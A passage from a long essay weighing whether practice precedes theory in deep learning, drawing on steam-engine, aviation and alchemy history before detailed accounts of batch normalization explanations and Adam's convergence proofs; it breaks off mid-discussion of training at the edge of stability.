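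Most engineers ignored Carnot's book. *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023), a history of the period, credits Macquorn Rankine, a Glasgow professor, with bringing the theory to them in the 1850s. John Elder, a marine engine builder in Rankine's circle, revived the double-cylinder engine, a Cornish idea from the 1780s. It passes the steam through a second cylinder to extract more work, and by 1857 Elder's ship *Valparaiso* was using 25% less coal than an equivalent single-cylinder ship. Rankine probably also advised Elder to surround the cylinders with hot steam. Watt had recommended this in 1769, but according to the same history, builders since then had insulated their cylinders only on a whim. The theory gave engineers a reason to choose these two old ideas from among many others.

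By about 1890 the best marine engines burned 1.5 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, while a typical ocean steamer of the 1860s had burned five. Visualizing Energy puts steam engines at 25% efficiency by the early twentieth century, less than three times the Cornish figure. That gain is modest compared with the earlier sixteenfold one, but efficiency gets harder to improve as an engine approaches its limit. Better steel also accounts for some of the later gain.

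The diesel engine is the clearer case of theory leading practice. Rudolf Diesel studied thermodynamics under Carl von Linde and, according to the biographical entry *Rudolf Diesel*, set out to design an engine that came close to Carnot's ideal cycle. Scientific American's *Rudolf Diesel and his Rational Engine* notes that he did not reach the ideal. The engine he developed in the attempt now powers most heavy transport.

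### What ignorance cost

Some of the trouble came from bad theory, which can be worse than none. Arthur Woolf, who built double-cylinder engines in the early 1800s, believed that steam at 20 pounds per square inch would expand to twenty times its volume before it fell to atmospheric pressure. If he was measuring from atmospheric pressure, Boyle's law, then about 140 years old, gives a factor of roughly two and a half. Woolf therefore made his first cylinder far too small, and when the engine failed he looked for a leak in the pistons. In 1838 another engineer, G. H. Palmer, argued from the fluid theory of heat that no steam engine could exceed a duty of 44 million, so the higher figures reported from Cornwall had to be exaggerated. Soon afterwards, a London waterworks measured a duty of 90.8 million, more than twice his limit.

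*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that steamboat boiler explosions killed some 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848. Popular theories of the cause were wrong. One was that water in an overheated boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. Another was that fresh water flashed into steam when it entered an overheated boiler, and the sudden pressure burst the metal.

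In the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia tested these ideas with federal money, apparently the first the government had given for private research. Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* describes how the investigators built one small boiler of glass so that they could see inside, and burst others in an abandoned quarry. They found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, and that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as violently as a sudden one. They learned this from nearly seven years of controlled experiments, without thermodynamics, which did not yet exist. Few people on the rivers read the results, because the institute printed only 500 copies apart from the version in its own journal.

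Steamboat boilers on the western rivers became much safer before Congress passed its first effective safety law in 1852, and much of the improvement came from mechanics rather than scientists. The yearly rates compiled by Langlois and colleagues average about 0.044 explosions per million person-miles for 1825–29 and 0.009 for 1847–51. Boilers tended to explode at the dock because the engine drove the pump that fed them, so they stopped getting water when the boat stopped. A separately powered pump solved the problem, although boatmen knew only that boilers low on water were prone to explode, not why.

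So ignorance did cause deaths, but practical people also learned to reduce the danger without understanding it. They could do this because a burst boiler is impossible to overlook.

### The Wright brothers' wind tunnel

LeCun also wrote that the airplane preceded flight aerodynamics. The Wright brothers did begin with a formula, which gave the lift on a wing as

L = k · S · V² · C

Here S is the area of the wing, V the speed of the air, and C a coefficient that depends on the wing's shape and angle. The brothers took C from tables by Otto Lilienthal, a German glider pioneer. The number k, for the pressure of moving air on a flat plate, was named after John Smeaton, who had also tested the steam engines. Its accepted value was 0.005.

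Their 1901 glider produced only a third of the lift that the formula predicted. They concluded from their own flights that k was nearer 0.0033, and NASA gives the modern value as 0.00326. This correction reduces the predicted lift to two-thirds of the original figure, which is still twice what the glider produced. That autumn they built a wind tunnel, with a balance that compared the lift on a small model wing with the drag on a flat plate. According to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission, they tested 38 model wings at 45 angles each. They were surprised to find Lilienthal's tables largely correct, but the tables described a different wing from the one they had built.

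The Wrights made progress by controlled experiment. They found that their predictive law failed and worked out which part was wrong. They had no explanation of lift, and for practical purposes neither did anyone else. The best-known theorem about bodies in moving fluids was d'Alembert's, from 1752, which proves that a body moving steadily through a frictionless fluid experiences no drag. The proof is sound, but real air has friction, and even a little friction changes the result completely.

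A usable theory arrived quickly once aircraft existed. Between 1902 and 1906, Wilhelm Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski published work relating lift to the circulation of air around the wing. Ludwig Prandtl's wing theory of 1918 let designers calculate the drag that comes with lift. For example, doubling the ratio of a wing's length to its width halves this drag at a given lift coefficient. Designers could now compare wings on paper and test only the promising ones in a wind tunnel.

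### Which theory came first?

Almost every invention follows some theories and precedes others. The steam engine preceded thermodynamics but followed the discovery of air pressure. Radio preceded information theory, as LeCun wrote, but James Clerk Maxwell's equations had predicted radio waves some twenty years before Heinrich Hertz produced them. LeCun's weakest example is the computer, because Alan Turing described a universal computing machine in 1936, about a decade before anyone built an electronic one.

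The machine ethicist Thomas Krendl Gilbert made a version of this objection to VentureBeat (2023). He argued that earlier engineering rested on natural science whose mechanisms people understood. An engineer can design a dam for a stream or a river because the same theory covers both, whereas large language models are "bigger than we know how to scientifically investigate". He has a point about air pressure and about Maxwell, but for more than a century engine builders had either no theory of heat engines or a false one. Size also mattered a great deal to them. Watt's small model failed partly because someone had scaled down a working engine without understanding what would change.

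Robbert Dijkgraaf, a physicist who then directed the Institute for Advanced Study, took LeCun's side in Quanta Magazine's *The Uselessness of Useful Knowledge*. He argued that knowledge can flow from practice to theory as well as in the more familiar direction, as when Einstein's relativity made satellite navigation accurate. Shipbuilders improved their hulls for thousands of years before scientists developed equations for the motion of fluids in the nineteenth century, and thermodynamics came out of the steam engine. The history supports him, but it doesn't show when theory will arrive. Carnot's book appeared 112 years after Newcomen's engine, and Dijkgraaf himself writes only that we can "hope" for a deeper understanding of AI.

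Kyunghyun Cho (2022), in *My opening statement at the ICML 2022 Debate*, argued that deep learning was never pure engineering. The organizers had assigned him this side, so the statement does not represent his considered view. Language models learn by predicting the next word, an idea Cho traces to Claude Shannon's work around 1950. The ReLU came into wide use around 2010, after two papers argued for it. One of them derived it as an approximation to a large group of simpler units.

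His best example is the shortcut connection. During training, the gradient for an early layer is a product of factors, one for each later layer. If each factor is 0.9, then after 100 layers the product is about 0.00003, and the early layers hardly learn. Sepp Hochreiter and Yoshua Bengio analyzed this problem mathematically in the early 1990s. A shortcut adds a layer's input to its output, so each factor becomes 1 plus something and the gradient can reach the early layers. Researchers still needed many years and several failed attempts to get from that analysis to today's networks. Cho's examples are explanations and derivations that suggested what to try but didn't guarantee that it would work, so LeCun could accept all of them and keep his position.

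Cryptography is a less comfortable comparison. Barak, in his post on Windows on Theory, wrote that he often likens the field before Shannon, Diffie and Hellman to alchemy. For centuries people invented ciphers and trusted them because they had failed to break them. Many Europeans considered the Vigenère cipher unbreakable until Friedrich Kasiski published a general attack in 1863. Shannon proved in 1949 that a random key as long as the message, used once, gives perfect secrecy. If a coin toss decides whether to flip a one-bit message, the result is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message was, so an eavesdropper learns nothing. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman showed how two strangers could agree on a key over an open line, using a calculation that is easy to do and seems hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that it is hard to reverse, and most guarantees even in modern cryptography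 depend on unproven assumptions like this one.

Trial and error served steam engine builders well because wasted fuel showed up in the coal bill. By contrast, people using a broken cipher may trust it for years because they can't tell that the enemy is reading their messages. The steam engine is therefore a better precedent for some deep learning failures than for others. A test set will reveal that a network misreads photographs, but it may not reveal failures that occur only on rare or hostile inputs.

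### What the alchemists did

Historians of chemistry have also revised the view of alchemy that Rahimi's insult relies on. Lawrence Principe and William Newman, in *Alchemy Tried in the Fire* (2002), studied the laboratory notebooks of George Starkey, an alchemist who worked in London in the 1650s and taught Robert Boyle. Starkey weighed his materials, wrote down what he expected to happen, ran the experiment and revised his plan when it failed. He also wanted to make gold, which was reasonable by the standards of his day. Most alchemists held the false theory that metals were compounds, so turning one into another looked like ordinary chemistry.

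Principe has repeated some of the old recipes himself. One, from a book published under the name of Basil Valentine, is for a golden glass made from antimony ore. His attempts with pure modern materials failed, but the glass formed when he used ore from eastern Europe, because that ore contains a little quartz. The recipe worked, but its author could not have known why, since the crucial ingredient was an impurity. Anyone who used a purer ore would have failed without learning the reason. This problem is closer to what worried Rahimi than the leeches he mentioned, which were part of conventional medicine. The alchemist Jan Baptist van Helmont opposed bleeding patients and challenged defenders of the practice to divide several hundred sick people by lot and compare the results, though there is no record that anyone accepted.

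The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared AI to alchemy long before Rahimi did. His 1965 paper for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, was about programs that followed explicit rules to prove theorems, play chess or translate. Progress had slowed after impressive early successes. Dreyfus thought the researchers resembled alchemists who had extracted mercury from what looked like dirt and concluded that gold would be next. He argued that the method would never reach its goal because human thinking relies on abilities that explicit rules could not capture, including a sense of what matters in a situation. Better results would answer Dreyfus's criticism but not Rahimi's, which was that nobody could say why the methods worked, though they plainly did.

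### Why researchers abandoned neural networks

LeCun also claimed that a taste for provable methods led the field to drop neural networks for over ten years, roughly from the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s. Proofs are usually blamed for ending an earlier period of neural network research too, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published theorems in 1969 about what simple one-layer networks cannot compute. In a 1996 study of that controversy, the sociologist Mikel Olazaran argued that the theorems left room for interpretation, and that people came to read them as fatal because a rival approach, based on rules and symbols, had won institutional support and funding.

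*Neurons Spike Back* (2018), by Dominique Cardon, Jean-Philippe Cointet and Antoine Mazières, gives LeCun some support for the later period. Kernel machines, which were easier to analyze, came to dominate, while neural network researchers were marginalized. Gilbert likewise told VentureBeat that LeCun's generation "had to fight very hard" to have its methods accepted as science.

But kernel machines were also good. In 1998 LeCun and his colleagues compared many methods on handwritten digits. Their best-known network had an error rate of 0.8% when they added distorted copies of the training digits, and a kernel machine with similar help matched it. A combination of several networks reached 0.7%. Given those results, a researcher could reasonably choose the kernel machine, which had a convex loss and fewer settings to tune. LeCun was right that his networks worked, since they were reading millions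 of bank checks a day by then, but they weren't clearly better on the problems most people could test.

Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, has attributed their slow progress instead to datasets thousands of times too small, computers millions of times too slow, badly chosen starting weights and the wrong nonlinearity. The timing fits his account fairly well. The network that changed most people's minds in 2012 was trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs using graphics processors, and its error rate in the ImageNet competition was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Neither the photographs nor the processors were available in 1998. The preference for proofs probably still did some harm, because it left fewer people working on neural networks, and more people might have found better starting weights and a better nonlinearity sooner.

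## Batch normalization: a method that outlived its explanation

Batch normalization is a small operation that engineers insert between the layers of a network to speed up training. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced it at Google in *Batch Normalization* (2015), and within a few years most image recognition networks used it. Rahimi treated it as a mystery in his speech, but its inventors had offered an explanation that most people accepted. That explanation turned out to be wrong or at least badly incomplete.

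### What the operation does

Take one unit in a network and collect its values for every example in a training batch. Batch normalization subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, and then rescales and shifts the result:

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

The scale γ and the shift β are parameters, so training sets them along with the weights. (The full formula also includes a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.)

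Suppose a batch has four examples and the unit's values are 3, 9, 11 and 17. The mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 5, so the normalized values are −1.4, −0.2, 0.2 and 1.4. If γ = 2 and β = 1, the next layer receives −1.8, 0.6, 1.4 and 3.8. If γ = 5 and β = 10, it receives the original values, so the network can undo the normalization if that helps.

Doubling the unit's incoming weights would double its values to 6, 18, 22 and 34 but leave the normalized values unchanged. The normalized values do depend on which examples share a batch. If the last value were 37 instead of 17, the first example's normalized value would change from −1.4 to about −0.9, even though that example was the same. After training, the network uses fixed averages from the training data so that its output for one photograph doesn't depend on the others.

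### Internal covariate shift

Ioffe and Szegedy tested the method on Inception, a leading network for classifying the ImageNet photographs:

| Network | Steps to reach 72.2% accuracy | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 31.0 million | 72.2% |
| Batch normalization added, nothing else changed | 13.3 million | 72.7% |
| Also 5 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.1 million | 73.0% |
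| Also 30 times the learning rate and other changes | 2.7 million | 74.8% |

The paper's headline figure of 14 times fewer steps comes from the third row, where the other changes included better shuffling of the examples and dropping a standard technique against memorization. Batch normalization alone accounts for a speedup of about 2.3 times, but it also made the higher learning rates possible. When Ioffe and Szegedy raised the original network's learning rate fivefold, its parameters grew until the computer could no longer represent them.

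Ioffe and Szegedy based their explanation on covariate shift, a statistical term for a difference between the inputs a system learned from and those it receives in use. Inside a network, each layer receives its inputs from the layers before it. Training changes all the layers at once, so the inputs to later layers keep changing, which they called internal covariate shift. They argued that later layers must keep readjusting to these changes, and that batch normalization speeds up training by holding the mean and variance of their inputs steady.

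The evidence that batch normalization worked by reducing covariate shift was thin. Ioffe and Szegedy trained a small digit-reading network with and without batch normalization and plotted how the inputs to one typical unit changed during training. With batch normalization the inputs were steadier and the accuracy was higher, but the plot cannot show that the steadier inputs caused the higher accuracy. Ioffe and Szegedy also suggested other benefits, such as less sensitivity to the size of the weights, and left the exact effect on gradients for further study. But the paper's title named covariate shift, and people repeated that explanation.

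### Adding the shift back

If batch normalization works by keeping each layer's inputs steady, making them unsteady again should remove the benefit. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues at MIT tried this in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained VGG, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. Batch normalization raised the network's test accuracy from 80% to 83% and made training much faster, but it hardly made the layers' inputs any steadier.

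They then added noise after every batch normalization layer. At each training step they drew a new average shift for every unit, between −0.5 and 0.5, and a new average scale, between 1 and 1.25, and they varied both slightly across examples. Normalized values have a standard deviation of 1, so a unit's mean could jump by a whole standard deviation from one step to the next. This made the layers' inputs less steady than in a network without normalization. The noisy network still trained almost as well as one with ordinary batch normalization, and much better than one without it.

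The experiment shows that a network can get nearly all the benefit of batch normalization without steady inputs. Unsteady inputs can still be harmful, since the same noise stopped the unnormalized network from training at all. Later normalization layers probably help the normalized network tolerate the noise, because each one removes much of the disturbance that reaches it.

A defender of the original explanation could object that the mean and variance are the wrong things to measure, so Santurkar and colleagues tried a broader definition of the shift. They computed the gradient for one layer, updated all the layers before it, and computed the gradient again on the same batch. If the earlier layers' updates change what the layer has to learn, the two gradients will differ. By this measure, batch normalization often increased the shift. The effect was strongest in 25-layer linear networks,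 which are similar to the one in Rahimi's demonstration but deeper. The two gradients were almost identical throughout training without batch normalization and almost unrelated with it, even though the network trained far better with it.

Finally, they replaced the standard deviation with other measures of size, such as the average absolute value or the largest value. These versions produced larger shifts in the layers' inputs than no normalization, but trained about as well as batch normalization.

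These experiments needed little compute. Each VGG run took 15,000 steps on a small benchmark, and someone could have done the noise test in 2015. By 2018 the original paper had more than 6,000 citations. Santurkar and colleagues cited the alchemy speech and thanked Rahimi and Recht for comments on a draft, and their work is a good example of the controlled experiments the two men had asked for. LeCun's side can fairly reply that engineers adopted batch normalization because it made their networks train faster, that it kept doing so after the explanation failed, and that it is hard to name anyone who built a worse network because they believed in internal covariate shift.

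The explanation also remained in use after it was refuted. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, concludes that it "seems not to be a valid explanation", but adds that it deserves no more criticism than thousands of similarly vague claims published every year. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still teaches that without batch normalization, later layers are "constantly chasing a moving target". Ioffe and Szegedy received a Test of Time award from ICML in July 2025. The award talk, *Batch Normalization* (2025), was subtitled "the right, the wrong, and the unexpected".

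### A smoother loss

Santurkar and colleagues proposed that batch normalization helps by making the loss smoother. At points during training, they moved different distances along the gradient and measured how much the loss and the gradient changed. Early in training, the gradient changed nearly 100 times as much without batch normalization as with it. A gradient that changes slowly stays accurate over a longer distance, so gradient descent can take larger steps.

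They also proved a theorem. Let g be the list of derivatives of the loss with respect to one unit's outputs, one for each of the m examples in a batch. Let ĝ be the same list after inserting batch normalization, and ŷ the normalized outputs. Then

‖ĝ‖² ≤ (γ²/σ²) × (‖g‖² − (Σgᵢ)²/m − (Σgᵢŷᵢ)²/m)

The two subtracted terms correspond to the parts of the gradient that batch normalization removes. Adding the same number to 3, 9, 11 and 17 doesn't change their normalized values, and neither does multiplying their distances from the mean by the same positive number, so neither change affects the loss. The factor in front can make the gradient larger if γ is larger than σ, but σ tended to be large in their networks.

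This guarantee is narrow. It compares two networks that differ by one normalization layer, at a single moment and with γ and β fixed. For the weights, which are what training changes, there is only a worst-case bound. A companion theorem about curvature needs further assumptions, and neither theorem implies that training will be faster.

Cohen and colleagues later found a more serious problem. When they trained networks by gradient descent on all the data at once, the sharpness rose to about 2/η, where η is the learning rate, and stayed there with or without batch normalization. The loss was therefore no smoother along the path that training took. One of Santurkar and colleagues' own plots fits this result, since at a learning rate of 0.1 their measure hovered around 20, which is 2/0.1, with and without batch normalization. Another of their plots showed a large difference in linear networks,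 but it measured smoothness over a distance 30 times longer than the training step, and the difference disappeared over the actual step.

The normalized network in Cohen and colleagues' comparison still trained faster at every learning rate, so something other than smoothness along the path must have helped. They acknowledge that smoothness over longer distances may explain why batch normalization tolerates larger steps.

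### Learning rates and shortcuts

Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding Batch Normalization*, attributed the benefit of batch normalization to the larger training steps it allows. Without it, their 110-layer network with shortcut connections trained only at a learning rate of 0.0001 and needed about 2,400 passes through the data. Batch normalization let them use a rate of 0.1 and 165 passes. When they trained the normalized network at the lower rate, it did no better than the unnormalized one. A single normalization layer at the end of the network gave about two-thirds of the improvement in accuracy.

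A theorem now explains part of why high learning rates are safe. As Ioffe and Szegedy had noticed, doubling the weights that feed a normalized unit leaves its output unchanged and halves the gradient. A step that is too large makes the weight vector longer, so later steps change its direction less. Arora, Li and Lyu (2018), in *Theoretical Analysis of Auto Rate-Tuning by Batch Normalization*, proved that gradient descent can use a fixed rate for these weights, say 0.3, and still approach a point where the gradient is zero, though that point need not be a good solution. The rate of progress matches the best bound for a well-tuned learning rate.

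High learning rates cannot be the whole explanation either. In *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks*, De and Smith (2020) found that with small batches, the best learning rates were similar with and without normalization, and well below the largest safe rates, yet the normalized networks were still more accurate. The networks had only 16 layers, which may be why the result differs from that of Bjorck and colleagues.

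De and Smith's own explanation applies to networks with shortcuts, where each block adds the output of a branch, f, to its input, giving x + f(x). At the start of training, an unnormalized branch has about the same variance as its input, so the variance doubles at every block and reaches about 10³⁰ after 100 blocks. A normalized branch has a variance of about 1 whatever its input, so the total grows only to about 100, and the hundredth branch contributes about 1% of it. Each deep block therefore barely changes its input at first, and gradients can pass back through the shortcuts nearly unchanged.

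If this is right, engineers should be able to replace batch normalization by shrinking the branches. De and Smith multiplied each branch by an adjustable number that started at zero, a method they called SkipInit. A 1,000-layer network then reached 94.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 94.6% with batch normalization. When the number started at 1, even a 100-layer network failed to train. They also tried dividing every block's output by √2, which stops the variance from growing but leaves the branch as strong as the shortcut. This failed at 1,000 layers, so stopping that growth was not enough.

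This is the best supported of the explanations, because it led to a prediction that could easily have failed. But it applies only to networks with shortcuts, and batch normalization also helped VGG, which has none. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) found that in deep networks without shortcuts, batch normalization can make gradients explode, which causes trouble beyond about 50 layers. Researchers often credit batch normalization with preventing exploding gradients, but whether it does seems to depend on the network's architecture.

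### Networks without batch normalization

Batch normalization has practical drawbacks, mostly because it mixes information between examples. Brock, De and colleagues (2021), in *High-Performance Large-Scale Image Recognition Without Normalization*, list several: it works poorly with small batches, causes subtle bugs when training runs on many machines, and lets a network use information from other examples as a shortcut on some tasks. This shortcut is a particular concern for models trained on sequences such as text.

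Language models therefore use other normalizers. Most are transformers, which represent each token (a word or part of one) as a long list of numbers. Layer normalization applies the same formula as batch normalization, but takes the mean and standard deviation over the numbers for a single token. RMSNorm, which the LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek models use, doesn't subtract the mean and divides each number by the root mean square of the list. If a token's numbers were 3, 9, 11 and 17, RMSNorm would divide them all by about 11.2. Neither method holds a unit's distribution steady across examples, which is another reason to doubt that batch normalization works by doing so.

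Brock and colleagues removed normalization from image networks by listing its known benefits and replacing them one at a time. They shrank the branches, following De and Smith. They standardized the weights instead of the units' values, which stops a deep network from giving nearly the same output for every input. They replaced the useful noise that random batches add with standard techniques against memorization. To train with large batches, they limited each unit's gradient to a small fraction of the size of its weights. One of the resulting networks matched the accuracy of a leading normalized network on ImageNet and trained up to 8.7 times faster, and the largest set a record of 86.5% accuracy. They also redesigned the architecture for speed, so these figures do not isolate the effect of removing normalization, but this is still the clearest case here of a better explanation leading to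 a better method.

The explanation did not carry over well to transformers. De and Smith had expected their argument to extend to them. But when Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers without Normalization*, tried SkipInit on an image transformer, it reached only 74.1% on ImageNet, against 82.3% with layer normalization. (They were promoting a rival method, though they tuned the learning rate for all the methods they compared.)

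### Replacing normalization with a curve

Zhu and colleagues, including LeCun, began by plotting the outputs of layer normalization layers in trained transformers against their inputs. For each token, the points lie on a straight line, because the layer only subtracts one number and divides by another. But tokens with extreme values have a larger standard deviation, so their lines are flatter. In the deeper layers, the lines together formed an S-shaped curve much like the function tanh. About 99% of the points lay in its nearly straight middle, and the curve squashed the rest.

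They replaced each normalization layer with the curve itself, a method they call Dynamic Tanh:

y = γ tanh(αx) + β

α is a parameter that usually starts at 0.5. At that value, and before γ and β are applied, the formula turns an input of 1 into 0.46, 2 into 0.76, and 50 into almost exactly 1. It transforms each number separately, without using means or standard deviations. With this formula, an image transformer reached 82.5% accuracy on ImageNet, slightly more than with layer normalization. LLaMA language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters finished training with a loss within 0.01 of the usual value. When Zhu and colleagues removed the tanh but kept α, training failed.

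In language models, the method needed carefully chosen starting values for α, with smaller values for wider networks, and nobody had derived what those values should be. It also struggled to replace batch normalization in older image networks. Work on removing normalization continued in 2026. *Geometry, Not Statistics* proposes a design without normalization for both image networks and transformers, and *LENS* replaces layer normalization together with softmax, the function that transformers use to turn scores into proportions.

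Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, looked for a better curve. They first changed one property at a time and found that the best curves were centred on zero, bounded, responsive near zero and always rising or always falling. They then tried 16 curves, and erf, the error function from statistics, did best. It reached 82.8% on the same ImageNet test and beat layer normalization on speech and DNA as well, but only tied with it on a small language model. With 16 candidates and gaps of a few tenths of a percent, part of the lead on ImageNet may be luck. The networks with erf fitted their training data slightly worse than the normalized ones, so any advantage they have must come from generalization, whereas Ioffe and Szegedy had introduced normalization mainly to speed up training.

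The mathematics came after the method. *On the Mathematical Relationship Between Layer Normalization and Dynamic Activation Functions* (2025) derives the tanh formula from RMSNorm with a simplifying step, and also derives a different curve that treats extreme values more like normalization does. Chen and colleagues included a curve of the second kind among their 16. It scored 82.3%, the same as layer normalization, while tanh scored 82.6%. The derivation may well explain why a simple curve can replace normalization, but it did not identify the best curve.

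## Training methods whose proofs do not match practice

Engineers kept using the optimizer Adam after its convergence proof failed, just as they kept using batch normalization after its explanation failed. *Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) presented the method with a theorem that it converges. Researchers at Google later showed that the theorem was false, but this hardly reduced Adam's popularity. By July 2026 the original paper had nearly 250,000 citations, according to *On the Convergence of Adam, Revisited* (Heilman and Mohanty, 2026). The convergence proofs for plain gradient descent are correct, but ordinary training violates their main assumption, and networks learn anyway.

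### Adam and its proof

Adam bases the step for each parameter on that parameter's recent gradients. If g is the current gradient for a parameter θ, each step computes

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − ηm/(√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of the gradient and v is a running average of its square. With the default settings, β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, m reflects roughly the last 10 steps and v the last 1,000. The constant ε is tiny and prevents division by zero. (The full method also corrects m and v for having started at zero.)

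Suppose one parameter's gradient is always 100 and another's is always 0.001. In both cases m/√v is about 1, so both parameters move by about η at every step. Gradient descent would move the first parameter 100,000 times as far as the second. If a parameter's gradient keeps changing sign, m stays near zero while v does not, so the steps become small.

The theorem is about online learning, in which the method sets its parameters at each step before it receives the loss function for that step, such as the loss on the next batch of data. Its regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single choice of parameters in hindsight. Kingma and Ba stated that Adam's regret after T steps grows no faster than √T. The average regret per step would then shrink to zero, with the bound falling tenfold for every hundredfold increase in steps.

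Even a correct proof of Adam's convergence would have guaranteed little about neural networks, because the theorem requires convex losses, a learning rate proportional to 1/√t, and a β₁ that decays towards zero. Kingma and Ba acknowledged that their analysis did not apply to nonconvex problems. For those they relied on experiments, in which Adam often beat other methods.

### A sequence that defeats Adam

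The counterexample in *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019, first presented in 2018) has no neural network, only one parameter x, confined between −1 and 1. The loss is Cx at every third step and −x at the two steps in between. If C = 3, the losses over three steps add up to 3x − x − x = x, so the best fixed choice is x = −1 and the worst is x = 1.

They set β₁ to 0 and β₂ to 1/(1 + C²), which is 0.1 here, so v depends mostly on the latest gradient. Once the cycle has settled, v is about 8.2 when the gradient is 3, and Adam moves x about 1.05 learning rates (3/√8.2) towards −1. Over the next two steps v falls to 1.7 and then 1.1, and Adam moves x 0.76 and then 0.97 learning rates towards 1. Dividing by √v gives the large gradient about the same weight as each small one, and there are two small ones for every large one. So x drifts to 1, the worst point available,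 and stays close to it.

Nobody trains networks with β₂ = 0.1. At 0.999, v would hardly change within three steps, and Adam would handle this sequence correctly. But Reddi and colleagues also proved that for any fixed β₁ and β₂ with β₁ < √β₂, which includes the usual settings, Adam fails on some sequence. In one of their experiments, with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.99, the slope was 1,010 once every 101 steps and −10 otherwise, and Adam again went to the wrong end. By the end of each cycle, the large gradient's contribution to v has decayed to 37% of its initial size, so the later steps are larger. Without momentum (β₁ = 0), the large gradient would move x about 8 learning rates in the right direction, and the hundred small ones would together move it about 10 in the wrong direction.

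The original proof went wrong by assuming that the effective step size, η/√v, never increases. For gradient descent with a shrinking learning rate this is true, but Adam's v can fall, and then the step size can rise. Reddi and colleagues proposed a repair called AMSGrad, which divides by the square root of the largest v so far. In the three-step example this is always about 8.2. The table shows how each method moves x, in units of the learning rate, with positive numbers for moves towards the worst point:

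| Gradient | Plain gradient descent | Adam | AMSGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3.00 | −1.05 | −1.05 |
| −1 | +1.00 | +0.76 | +0.35 |
| −1 | +1.00 | +0.97 | +0.35 |
| Total | −1.00 | +0.68 | −0.35 |

AMSGrad also did better than Adam in the paper's tests on small image classifiers, and the paper won a best paper award at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference. However, AMSGrad's convergence proof was also flawed. In *On the Convergence Proof of AMSGrad and a New Version*, Tran and Le (2019) found that the proof treated unequal hyperparameters as equal, as the original Adam proof had, and they supplied a new one.

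Heilman and Mohanty report that Adam still appears to be more widely used than AMSGrad, the repaired version. According to their list of settings for well-known language models, GPT-3 used Adam with β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95, and Llama 2 and DeepSeek-V3 used the same values with AdamW, a variant that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step. These values fall within the range that Reddi and colleagues' theorem covers. Setting β₂ to 0.95 also shortens the memory of v from about 1,000 steps to about 20, although Reddi and colleagues had concluded that guaranteed convergence requires a long memory.

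### What later proofs guarantee

The counterexample is compatible with Adam's practical success because the two cases choose the settings and the problem in a different order. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Adam Can Converge Without Any Modification On Update Rules*, pointed out that Reddi and colleagues choose β₁ and β₂ first and then construct a problem on which Adam fails. Engineers start with a problem and then tune the settings. Gradient descent also fails if the learning rate η is fixed first, since it diverges on a quadratic with curvature above 2/η, but people don't usually consider it broken for that reason.

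They proved that if the problem is fixed before β₁ and β₂ are chosen, unmodified Adam converges when β₂ is above some threshold and β₁ < √β₂. Convergence here means that the gradient approaches zero, which does not guarantee a good solution. Even this requires every batch's gradient to be zero at the same points, which can happen when an overparameterized network fits all its training data. Otherwise, Adam is only guaranteed to get into the neighbourhood of a point where the overall gradient is zero. If β₂ is too small, Adam diverges to infinity on some problems.

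This was progress because earlier proofs needed assumptions far from practice. Zhang and colleagues calculated that one 2020 result for Adam required β₁ to be below 0.0000001, when the usual value is 0.9. They also ran Adam with 2,500 combinations of β₁ and β₂ on two image datasets. The training loss was low for almost any β₁ when β₂ was large, and about 1.4 times higher when both were small.

The expanded version of this work, *Adam Converges Without Any Modification On Update Rules* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), suggests raising β₂ when training goes badly with small batches, because the threshold for β₂ is lower with larger batches. This may partly explain why language models, which train on very large batches, do well with a β₂ of 0.95. But engineers had settled on that value by experiment, and the theorem does not give the threshold for a particular network.

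In 2026 Heilman and Mohanty showed that if δ is small enough, gradients of 2 + δ, −1 and −1, repeated forever, can keep Adam from reaching the best possible average loss. This holds for every fixed setting of β₁ and β₂, including those with β₁ ≥ √β₂, and also when the three gradients come in random order with the same frequencies. The theorem is more general than the 2018 one, but the excess loss can be tiny. With the default settings, their formulas require δ to be below about 0.00005. Adam's average loss is then less than 0.00004 above the best possible, a difference too small to notice in practice.

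### Training at the edge of stability

Many convergence proofs for plain gradient descent rest on an inequality known as the descent lemma. If the sharpness of the loss is never more than S, then after one step

new loss ≤ old loss − ½η(2 − ηS)‖∇L‖²

When S is below 2/η, the loss must fall at every step until the gradient reaches zero. When S is above 2/η, the subtracted term is negative and the lemma allows the loss to rise. The factor 1 − ηλ for a quadratic gives the same limit. An engineer might hope to keep S below the limit by choosing a small enough η at the start.

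Cohen and colleagues tested this in 2021 by measuring the sharpness throughout training. One of their networks had two hidden layers of 200 units and learned to classify 5,000 CIFAR-10 photographs. They used full-batch gradient descent, in which every step uses all 5,000 photographs, so sampling added no randomness. With a very small learning rate, the sharpness rose almost continuously, which they called progressive sharpening. With η = 0.01, the sharpness rose until it reached 2/η, or 200.

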